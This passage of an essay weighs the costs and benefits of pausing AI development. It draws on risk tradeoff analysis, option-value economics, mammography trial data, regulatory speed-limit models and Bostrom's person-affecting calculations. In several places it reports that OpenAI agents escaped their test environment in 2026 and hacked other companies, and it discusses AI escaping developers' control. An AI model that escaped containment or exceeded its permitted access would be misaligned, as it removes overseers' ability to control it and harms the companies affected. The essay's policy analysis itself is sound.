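Some critics accept that precautions have side effects but deny that those side effects are usually as bad as the original danger. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, made this reply during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. In *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, it argued that opponents of precaution talk as if every choice had equivalent risks on both sides. A walker who sees a dark pool that might be quicksand should go round it, unless the detour is deadly too. Likewise, if people can save energy instead of drilling more offshore wells, they avoid a risk of irreversible damage without taking on any appreciable new risk.

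This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that two risks are equal because both exist. It does not contradict Sunstein, who also wants to compare them, although he thinks harmful side effects are the norm. The same group admits that if the alternative to offshore drilling is nuclear power, both sides carry risks that must be weighed. The group also notes that Sunstein had acknowledged that cost–benefit analysis might be the wrong tool when losses could be irreversible.

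An AI pause looks more like choosing between oil and nuclear power than like saving energy, because it could delay medical advances and help developers who ignored it. These harms might be much smaller than the danger of going ahead, but showing that takes more than pointing out that the two sides are different.

Side effects can also be good. Steel complains that experts who study the side effects of regulation tend to mention only the harmful ones, which biases them against regulating. Manson replies that this is a fault in the experts, not in the method. Applied evenly, the method would have to count any progress that safety researchers made during a pause in AI development, as well as the treatments that the pause delayed.

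In another answer to the charge of paralysis, *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007) recommends leaning towards preserving the environment when irreversible harm is possible, while revising decisions as people learn more. A six-month pause with a review at the end fits this advice better than an indefinite ban does. But the advice to preserve is harder to apply to AI than to a forest, because the present includes both human control over the world's future, which most people would like to keep, and today's death rate from cancer, which hardly anyone would. Pausing only the training of more powerful models would reduce this conflict, since hospitals and drug researchers could go on using the models they already had.

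## How can the harms of restricting AI be compared with the harms it prevents?

A halt to training more powerful models would deprive people of different things than a ban on medical AI would. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995) sets out a method, called risk tradeoff analysis, for comparing such losses with the danger that a restriction reduces. The analyst starts with the target risk, which is the danger officials want to reduce, and then looks for countervailing risks, which are harms that the measure causes or increases.

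Airbags are a simple example. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) gives US government figures for the years up to 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Driver-side airbags therefore saved about 79 people for each person they killed, while passenger-side airbags saved only about five.

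### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), Esty's review of their book, explains the four resulting kinds of tradeoff. The examples below apply them to AI.

| Tradeoff | Type of harm | People harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A stop on training leaves safety researchers without newer models to study, so they learn less about preventing a loss of control |
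| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A health service bans AI from reading scans to protect patients' privacy, and doctors miss more of those patients' tumours |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A country bans the sale of voice-cloning software, so the company sells it abroad and fraudsters cheat people there instead |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A country withholds a model that could help criminals rob its banks, and malaria patients abroad wait longer for a new drug |

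Sorting harms this way helps because officials overlook some kinds more than others. Graham and Wiener think officials are most likely to miss a harm when the people who suffer it have no say in the decision, or when it falls outside their agency's responsibilities. Patients who would benefit from an undiscovered drug are easy to overlook because they don't yet know it would help them and can't lobby for it. But people not yet born can't lobby either, and they could lose a great deal in an AI catastrophe.

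The four categories do not show how large a harm is or whether it is reversible, so analysts have to judge both separately. Wiener's goal is to maximize the reduction in the target risk minus the countervailing risk. He notes that only the extra harm counts. When workers remove asbestos from a building, for example, the relevant figure is how much more dangerous that work is than the jobs they would otherwise have had. Likewise, the harm of banning an AI tool is how much worse off people would be with whatever they used instead.

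### What each restriction would take away

Breast screening is one of the few areas where researchers have measured that difference well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. For the other half, AI software chose which scans needed two readers and which needed only one, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

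Screening with AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. For every 1,000 women with breast cancer, radiologists using the software would miss about 195 cases instead of 262. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The software also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. These results do not measure how many lives the software saved, because finding a cancer earlier does not always change whether the patient survives.

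A ban on training more capable models would leave this benefit in place. The hospitals used version 1.7 of Transpara, a specialised program for reading mammograms, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4. The developer could also keep improving the program, unless the ban covered small specialised models. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7, though it was no better at flagging the cancers that screening had missed.

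Under a training ban, people would lose whatever the more capable models would have added, such as new drugs. Those benefits could be far more valuable than better screening, but nobody can measure them in a trial because the models don't exist.

A limit on deploying existing models could immediately end the screening benefit if it covered mammography software, but a limit on chatbots would not. Limits on deployment also do little about dangers that arise inside AI companies. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were unreleased, so a restriction on public release would not have stopped them.

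A rule that applied only to medicine could either ban AI or require testing. A ban would prevent the extra cancer detections, while a testing requirement would only delay them. Transpara has already met such requirements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that American and European regulators allow its sale.

Delaying a medical AI system to test it can also benefit patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography system in Britain. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system caught 54.1% of cancers, while the first radiologist to read them had caught 43.7%. But researchers also ran it on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. These scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flagged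 a possible cancer. A hospital that had skipped this check might have missed tumours or called back healthy women.

The Swedish trial is therefore good evidence against a broad limit on deployment or a ban on medical AI, but weak evidence against a pause in frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models. Opponents of a pause need to point to benefits that only future models could bring, the largest of which would be the lives that superintelligence might save. So the main harm and the main benefit of a pause are both forecasts.

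### Reducing both risks at once

Officials can sometimes reduce one risk without increasing another. In the airbag case, making the bags inflate less forcefully would spare some children but save fewer adults, whereas a "smart" airbag could save more adults and kill fewer children. Graham and Wiener call changes that reduce both risks "risk-superior".

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed something similar for AI in 2026. Its main concern is AI systems that do AI research with little human involvement, because they might improve faster than people could check them. Under the proposal, experts would agree in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If companies did such research, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to safety research or to wider use of the AI they already had. By contrast, a ban on new data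 centres would slow the dangerous research but also leave less computing power for hospitals and scientists.

The proposal would probably avoid some of the harm of a general slowdown, and IFP thinks AI could still advance much faster under it than it does today. But the proposal works only if experts can tell which research is dangerous, and IFP concedes that the risks are hard to evaluate with current evidence. The proposal might also delay discoveries that depend on the restricted research.

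### The missing side benefits

Steel's complaint that experts mention only the harmful side effects of regulation is also the main criticism of risk tradeoff analysis. The lawyers Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), call good and bad side effects "mirror images" and see no reason to study only one kind. For example, the United States tightened its limits on carbon monoxide from cars to make the air cleaner, and as a side effect, fewer people died from breathing exhaust fumes in accidents and suicides. An analyst who looked only for harmful side effects would not have counted the lives saved.

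Rascoff and Revesz trace the bias to the method's history. The method gained support alongside cost–benefit analysis during two periods of hostility to regulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and again when Republicans won Congress in 1994. Rascoff and Revesz do not accuse everyone who uses the method of sharing that hostility.

One of their examples is a dispute over ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted stricter limits because ozone near the ground damages people's lungs. Industry groups replied that this ozone also blocks ultraviolet light, so less of it would mean more skin cancer and cataracts. An appeals court agreed that the agency had to consider this, and one judge called it "bizarre" to look at only half of a substance's effects on health. The agency later concluded that the extra harm was negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner air.

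Graham and Wiener acknowledged that regulation can have good side effects, but they expected these to be rarer than bad ones because, they argued, well-organised groups persuade officials to shift risks onto people who aren't represented. Rascoff and Revesz replied that this explains only the two of the four kinds of tradeoff in which the harm moves to different people. The argument gives no reason to expect good side effects to be rare in general.

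Suppose a government slows AI development to reduce the danger of losing control of it. IFP's discussion of other risks suggests several side benefits:

- companies and hospitals might fix more security flaws before criminals got stronger hacking tools;
- governments would have longer to prepare for viruses designed with AI's help;
- a single company would be less likely to get so far ahead that it gained great economic or political power;
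- the public might be less likely to demand a cruder restriction after a serious accident.

These benefits need evidence as much as the side harms do. Some would disappear if only one country slowed down, because criminals could use tools developed elsewhere. Analysts must also avoid counting a benefit twice. If the target risk is loss of control, for example, progress in alignment research is already part of the main benefit and should not appear again on this list.

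Double counting can also exaggerate the harms of a slowdown. If a pause left people poorer, some might die as a result. Wiener treats such deaths as another way of expressing the economic cost, separate from countervailing risks. Rascoff and Revesz see too little difference between these deaths and countervailing risks to treat them differently. Either approach can work, but an analyst who adds the deaths to the full value of the lost income has probably counted part of the loss twice.

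### When other countries respond

The effect of a restriction may depend on how other governments respond. IFP warns that rules enforced only in the United States might put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and a less careful developer might then take the lead.

Imagine that a restriction would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if every major country joined, but would increase it by 1 point if only one country took part. If *p* is the probability that the others join, the expected reduction in percentage points is

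4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1.

The restriction reduces the danger on average only if *p*, the probability that other countries join, is greater than 20%. Officials have to estimate *p* separately, and they may be able to raise it. Countries are more likely to join if they can check that the others are complying, which is one reason IFP wants governments to invest in ways of verifying an agreement.

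### The American debate over catastrophic risk

Since 1993, US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The White House's budget office explains how in Circular A-4. Sunstein (2014) describes how difficult this is when the possible costs and benefits both range widely and regulators can't say how likely each figure is. Some economists call this situation uncertainty, as opposed to risk, where people can measure the probabilities.

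One response is to stop calculating and use a precautionary rule such as maximin, which chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues against this in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. Like the strong precautionary principle, maximin would rule out a valuable drug over a 0.001% chance of widespread harm. It also provides no way to choose when every option leaves some chance of the worst outcome. AI is plausibly such a case, since neither a pause nor continued development would reduce the chance of human extinction to zero.

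Phillips-Robins also argues that officials can't avoid judging probabilities. Someone who crosses a road has judged that a crash is unlikely, even if they never put a number on it, and a government that decides not to regulate AI has made a similar judgement. Critics answer that getting someone to state a probability doesn't make it worth acting on. The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of a political scientist's estimate of the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Phillips-Robins replies that officials should try to improve their estimates, because the alternative, rules of thumb, suffers from the same human biases. This is a good argument for stating the assumptions behind a decision, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable.

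Even careful estimates can lead to strange conclusions when the worst outcomes are extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for climate change. Suppose scientists estimate a 5% chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the world by more than 5°C. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming of more than about 6°C is very unlikely. If they follow a "fat-tailed" curve, which makes extreme outcomes much more likely, the chance of warming above 10°C could exceed 1%. Weitzman showed that, under some assumptions, a fat-tailed curve makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention.

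Phillips-Robins rejects that conclusion because no loss can be greater than human extinction, and people do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. But analysts then have to choose a value for extinction, and the result depends heavily on their choice. Richard Posner, the judge who argued for early cuts in greenhouse gases, put the minimum at $600 trillion. At that value, a rule that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million, and one that lowered it by one in a thousand would be worth $600 billion. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say which reduction an AI regulation would achieve.

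Phillips-Robins suggests giving little weight to claims of enormous benefits that rest on weak evidence, and relying more on what similar policies have done before. This is meant to keep tiny chances of preventing extinction from dominating the calculation. Many AI researchers do not think the chance of catastrophe is tiny, but any one rule might still change it only very slightly.

Phillips-Robins therefore proposed changing Circular A-4 so that agencies would calculate costs and benefits for catastrophic risks and explain in words why a policy made sense. The budget office revised the circular in November 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew the revision in January 2025, according to Robinson, a Harvard specialist in the subject. The circular applies only to formal regulations by federal agencies, so even a better version would not require anyone to analyse a voluntary pause by AI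 companies.

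## Is waiting still worth more when waiting is irreversible too?

A risky project can look worthwhile on average and still be a mistake if people could have learned more by waiting. Economists have studied this advantage of waiting since the 1970s, mostly for forests and pollution. It is a clear reason for caution when only the risky choice is irreversible. But a pause in AI development might also be hard to undo. Whether waiting is still better then depends on how much people would learn during the pause and how likely they would be to get stuck in it.

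### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher, whose work informed the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, published the best-known version of the argument in 1974. They asked whether the authorities should preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, but if they allow logging now, they can't undo it. So if they expect to know more next year about what the forest is worth, they should count the lost choice against logging now.

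Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain figure with its average and treat the average as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because they overlook the chance to find out the true figure first.

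Many economists call the benefit of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher later gave three conditions for it, which Sunstein quotes:

- people are uncertain about the future costs and benefits of their options;
- they can expect to become less uncertain as time passes;
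- at least one of the options is irreversible.

When all three conditions hold, the reversible options deserve extra weight. If people would know no more next year than they do today, waiting gains them nothing.

Even when the conditions hold, people shouldn't wait for ever. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke concluded that a firm considering an investment it can't undo should go ahead once it would lose more from further delay than it expects to gain from new information.

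If an AI pause might be permanent too, there is no reversible option to favour, so Fisher's conditions don't clearly support either pausing or continuing.

### What climate economists found

Climate economists have studied this problem in detail. The irreversible spending Sunstein pointed to, which economists call a sunk cost, is a reason to delay cutting emissions, while the lasting damage from warming is a reason to start early. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, analysed both together, treating the lasting damage a policy prevents as a "sunk benefit". Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, weighed the risk of having to cut emissions hurriedly later against the risk of being too cautious now.

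Neither consideration always outweighs the other. Charles Kolstad, in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), found that the permanence of pollution matters less than one might expect, because a government that learns a gas is more harmful than it thought can usually respond by emitting less from then on. Its past emissions limit its choices only if it would now like to take gas back out of the air. Alistair and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), showed that the prospect of learning more doesn't always justify deeper emissions cuts today and can justify smaller ones.

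Later work was more favourable to the original argument. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning favours the flexible choice in more situations than economists had recognised, although there are exceptions.

Kolstad's point applies to AI too. Whether a decision to build an AI system is permanent matters only if people might later want to reverse it. They wouldn't want to if the system was harmless, but they certainly would if it had taken control from them.

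AI also differs from climate change in how much people risk by putting off protection. A government that waits another year to cut emissions adds one more year's gas to the atmosphere and can reconsider next year. But if a single new AI model could cause a catastrophe, a government that let a company train one more might never get to reconsider. The climate argument for putting off expensive protection is therefore weaker for AI, unless the danger would also build up gradually and visibly.

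### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a powerful new AI. There is a 90% chance that the AI is safe and brings benefits worth 100 units, and a 10% chance that it causes a disaster worth −800. Never building it is worth 0. On average, building it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10.

That is better than never building it. But the government could also make the company wait while researchers study the danger, at a cost of 5 units in delayed benefits. If the research is certain to show whether the AI is safe, the company will build it only if it is. Waiting is then worth

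0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85.

The government should wait, even though the AI is probably safe. A planner who looked only at the average of +10 would build at once and give up 75 units, which is the mistake Henry warned of.

This result depends on irreversibility. Suppose the company could switch off a dangerous AI after it had done only 50 units of harm. Building now would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, the same as waiting, so the government would gain nothing from the delay.

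Research might also miss the danger. Let *d* be the probability that researchers discover the danger if it is real, and assume that they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the company builds the AI. Waiting is then worth

5 + 80*d*.

This is more than 10 if *d* is greater than about 0.06. So the government should wait even if researchers would discover only one real danger in every 16. If they would discover none, waiting wastes 5 units.

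Now let *q* be the probability that the pause becomes permanent, in which case nobody gets the benefits and the result is −5. If the research is certain to settle the question, waiting is worth 90(1 − *q*) − 5. This is more than 10 as long as *q* is below about 0.83, so the government should pause even if it thinks the pause will probably be permanent.

The government can tolerate much less risk of getting stuck if safety research is weaker. The limit on *q* falls to 0.5 if researchers would discover a quarter of real dangers, and to about 0.17 if they would discover only a tenth. People who expect little from safety research therefore have more reason to worry about a permanent ban.

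These limits also assume that getting stuck without the AI does no further harm. If it caused another 60 units of harm, perhaps because AI would have helped with other dangers, the limit with perfect research would fall from 0.83 to 0.5.

A worse disaster has the opposite effect. If the disaster were worth −8,000, building now would be worth −710. Even if researchers who could discover a quarter of real dangers had found none, building would still do more harm than good on average, so the government should keep waiting for better research. People who think extinction is that much worse than anything else have little reason to fear a long pause.

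In the example, both sides can appeal to option value, because a pause preserves the choice not to build a dangerous AI but endangers the choice to build a safe one. A government that expects to have trouble lifting a pause has some reason to put off *pausing* until it knows more, just as Arrow and Fisher's authorities had reason to put off logging. That reason holds only if the government can learn about the danger before the disaster happens. The value of *q* depends on how often real restrictions end, so it can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone.

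### Do people learn by waiting or by using AI?

The example assumes that researchers can learn about the danger while the company waits. Economists who model AI disagree about whether this is realistic.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model industries choosing between an old technology and a new one, such as AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries using it won't be able to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn this at the same rate however few industries have adopted the technology.

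In this model, an industry should switch only when its immediate yearly gain is greater than

chance of a disaster that year × chance of getting stuck × loss from getting stuck.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. They doubled experts' median estimate of AI's existential risk to allow for lesser disasters. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology then get stuck. The formula's first two terms therefore start at 0.01 (0.2 × 0.05) and 0.5, so the yearly gain must exceed 0.5% of the loss.

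The loss from getting stuck with the new technology can be enormous because it continues indefinitely. Suppose the technology would let an industry's output grow by 2.6% a year instead of 2%, but after a disaster would do yearly damage worth three times what the industry produces with it. Getting stuck would then cost about 193 times the industry's present yearly output. To justify switching at the start, the technology would have to almost double what the industry produces.

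Under the same assumptions, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The safest industries should adopt the new technology first, and the rest should follow at an increasing rate until all of them use it after about 40 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a better technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay loses little value when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But industries where the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

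Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting these figures, which are not forecasts. Adoption is so slow partly because the two technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters gain almost nothing at first. AI that already saves an industry a lot of work would justify switching earlier. The model also concerns how quickly industries should use a technology, not how quickly companies should develop it. An AI that escaped from its developer's computers could do harm even if no other industry had adopted it.

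The model still supports regulation, because companies suffer only part of the damage they might cause and so tend to adopt the technology too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting industries with little potential for harm use it freely, while delaying the most dangerous uses until a disaster looks unlikely.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may have to use AI to discover what is wrong with it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once it is in wide use. In his model, the more widely people use AI in the first of two periods, the more likely a regulator is to notice any harm before the second begins.

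Suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 per period but has a 35% chance of also doing damage worth 300 per period. On average, it loses 5 per period, so a regulator who could learn nothing would forbid it. But if the regulator can see in the first period whether the AI does damage, and withdraw it if so, allowing everyone to use it is worth −5 in the first period and 0.65 × 100 = 65 in the second, a total of 60.

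If nobody can withdraw the AI, full use from the start loses 10 over the two periods. The regulator does better by allowing half as much use at first and expanding it only if no harm appears. This is worth −2.5 in the first period and 12.5 in the second, a total of 10. In Gans's model, irreversibility is therefore a reason to start cautiously, but some early use can still be better than none.

The table compares his results for the first period with those for a regulator who can't learn anything. An optimist thinks, on present evidence, that AI will do more good than harm, and a pessimist thinks the opposite.

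| How the regulator learns | If people can withdraw the AI | If people can't withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| From people using AI | Allow more use | Optimists allow less; some pessimists allow more |
| From laboratory research | No change | Optimists allow less; pessimists make no change |

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people would survive and could learn from. Human extinction would leave no regulator to apply what was learned. Nobody can count on a smaller failure coming before a catastrophe, but if one does and gives warning, his argument can still apply. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in 2026, for example, people learned something about the danger that they might not have learned from studying weaker models.

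### Speed limits and small trials

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up the development or deployment of a technology and can never scale it back. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator does. It is also more willing to take risks, because it bears only part of any harm or gets an outsized share of any gains. The regulator can tax the company or limit what it does, but doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants.

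Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that guarantees society the most benefit, whatever the company knows or wants. They prove that an adaptive speed limit does this. The regulator works out how fast it would choose to scale up the technology, given the evidence it has, and forbids the company to go any faster. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes. The regulator changes the limit as evidence arrives.

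In this model, a risk-loving company goes slower than the limit only when it has good reason to, for instance because it expects to learn more by waiting. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, a delay that is worthwhile for the company is worthwhile for society too. Letting it decide when to go slower is therefore less risky than it may seem.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with the best worst case, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Their earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning by doing and led to a somewhat different rule, a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

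A pause is a speed limit of zero. Under an adaptive limit, the regulator would impose a pause when the evidence was bad enough and lift it when the evidence improved. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator acts in society's interest and can change the limit freely, which corresponds to *q* = 0 in the worked example. They show how a well-run pause could keep both choices open, but not whether real governments would run one well. They also don't settle where the limit should be or who should set it.

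Koh and Sanguanmoo do think that the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That outcome is weak evidence that going ahead was the right decision. In the worked example, building now turns out well nine times out of ten, but it is still the wrong choice if research would reveal the danger. They were also writing in June 2026, the month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies.

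Waiting can also give researchers time to make AI safer, which Koh and Sanguanmoo add as an extension. But Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time is valuable only if safety research produces protections in that time.

People can also run a small trial instead of waiting or going ahead in full. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares these three choices for a company considering installing AI. Tewari, who works for an investment firm, finds that a trial is better than waiting when what the company learns is worth more than the trial costs. Rapid progress in AI can make it sensible to experiment now but install a full system later, because a system installed today might not benefit much from future improvements.

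A company that runs a failed trial of office software loses only what it spent. A trial of a dangerous AI might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Return to the worked example, and suppose that waiting would let researchers discover a quarter of real dangers. A trial that also costs 5 units would reveal half of them, but if the AI is dangerous, there is a one-in-five chance that the trial itself sets off the disaster. The trial is worth

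5 + 80 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 37,

whereas waiting is worth only 25. The trial also leaves a lower overall chance of disaster, 6% instead of 7.5%, because a company that waits and finds nothing goes on to build the AI anyway. If researchers could discover more than 40% of real dangers without running the AI, waiting would be better.

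## How do deaths caused by delay weigh against the risk of killing everyone?

The worked example of waiting used arbitrary units, scoring a disaster at −800 and a short delay at −5. Bostrom measures both in years of human life. On that scale, delay loses many years of life, and he finds that people alive today could have reason to accept very dangerous AI.

He reaches this result from a person-affecting view, on which only the welfare of existing people matters. His paper leaves aside the impersonal view, on which the good lives of possible future people also count, so extinction is a far larger loss.

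Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because someone who refuses to play goes home in good health. He compares it instead to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and without an operation they will probably die within months. The operation might kill them at once, but if it succeeds they gain many years of better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they might die first.

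The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. That is true of each person now alive but not of humanity, because new generations replace the people who die. So the reply works only for someone who already accepts the person-affecting view.

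### How a 97% risk can pass the test

Suppose a person has the same chance of dying every year, *m*. On average they will live another 1/*m* years, so a yearly risk of 2.5% means 40 more years. Let *q* be the quality of each year, and let 0 and 1 stand for life before and after superintelligence. If nobody ever launches it, an existing person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. If someone launches it now, with a probability *p* that it kills everyone at once, the same person can expect (1 − *p*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

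(1 − *p*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀,

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If those years are no better than today's, the highest acceptable probability *p* that superintelligence kills everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. By this test, even people who were 90% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should launch it.

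If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The test compares launching now with *never* launching, but most supporters of a pause want superintelligence later, once it is safe. A dying patient might accept a 97% risk if the only alternative were no operation, but would be foolish to accept it if another surgeon could operate next month at a risk of 10%.

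### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore turns from whether to launch to when. In his basic timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk is shrinking. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The starting risk affects only how long that takes. It takes 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

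In this model, developers should wait until the risk falls to about 3% if research halves it every year, but launch at any risk below 69% if research cuts it by only 1% a year. Slow safety progress is a reason to launch sooner because people gain little by waiting and may die first. This conclusion, which many readers will find hard to accept, follows from counting only people who are already alive.

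Three further assumptions change the best delay. The table shows their effects as Bostrom adds them one at a time.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Future years count for 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
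| Extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years makes people more cautious. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about 5% of a year today, so the prospect of living 1,400 years loses most of its value. If life would be better after the launch, that has the opposite effect, because waiting means spending longer in worse conditions.

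Diminishing value means that ten more years matter less to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390 than to someone who would otherwise die at 30. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Drawing on studies of how people value length of life, he assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling the length of a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so someone with these preferences would want at least a 60% chance of winning to take the bet.

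He concludes that most of the best delays are modest. If safety research is fast enough to halve the risk every year, the best delay from a starting risk of 20% is between 1.9 and 2.6 years under every set of assumptions in the table. The conclusion is much less reliable if research is slow. In the last column of the table, a 3% discount rate alone changes the best delay from zero to 29 years.

### What one year of waiting costs

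It is easier to compare deaths with danger over a single year. Suppose the risk is 20% today and people care only about being alive after the launch. If developers launch now, each person has an 80% chance of survival. If they wait a year, a fraction *m* of people will die of ordinary causes, but the risk will fall by some amount *x*. Waiting is better if

(1 − *m*) × (0.80 + *x*) > 0.80.

The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. At that death rate, waiting a year is better if safety research lowers the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to 19.4%. At the 2.5% annual death rate in Bostrom's model, research would have to lower the risk by about 2 points.

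The model's constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average for how many years people have left, but the wrong timing for their deaths. Much of the world's population is young, so relatively few people will die in the next few years and many more will die decades from now. The model therefore predicts more than three times as many deaths in the first year of a delay as would actually occur.

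Using 0.76% instead of 2.5% in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay in the table's first cell from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a faster rate, but 8 months looks much too short.

Even at a death rate of 2.5%, people would lose little by waiting longer than the model's best delay of 8 months. One reader of the Bostrom paper rebuilt the model and tried a delay of 11 years instead. Average remaining life fell from about 1,120 years to 1,008, a loss of 10%, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. People alive today who care even moderately about their descendants might well accept that trade-off.

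A similar rule applies to humanity as a whole. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as exposure to nuclear war, from transition risk, which comes from taking a step, such as launching a superintelligence, no matter how slowly it is taken. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly state risk.

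Binder's rule usually allows a longer wait than a person-affecting rule, because the deaths of individual patients do not threaten humanity's survival. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. With an AI risk of 20%, waiting another year would then be worthwhile if research lowered that risk by just 0.08 percentage points. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish developers trying to save their own lives should accept a higher risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

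### Safety gains once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have built a superintelligence but not yet deployed it. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it, and use its abilities in their work. They would soon solve the easiest problems, and progress would slow again.

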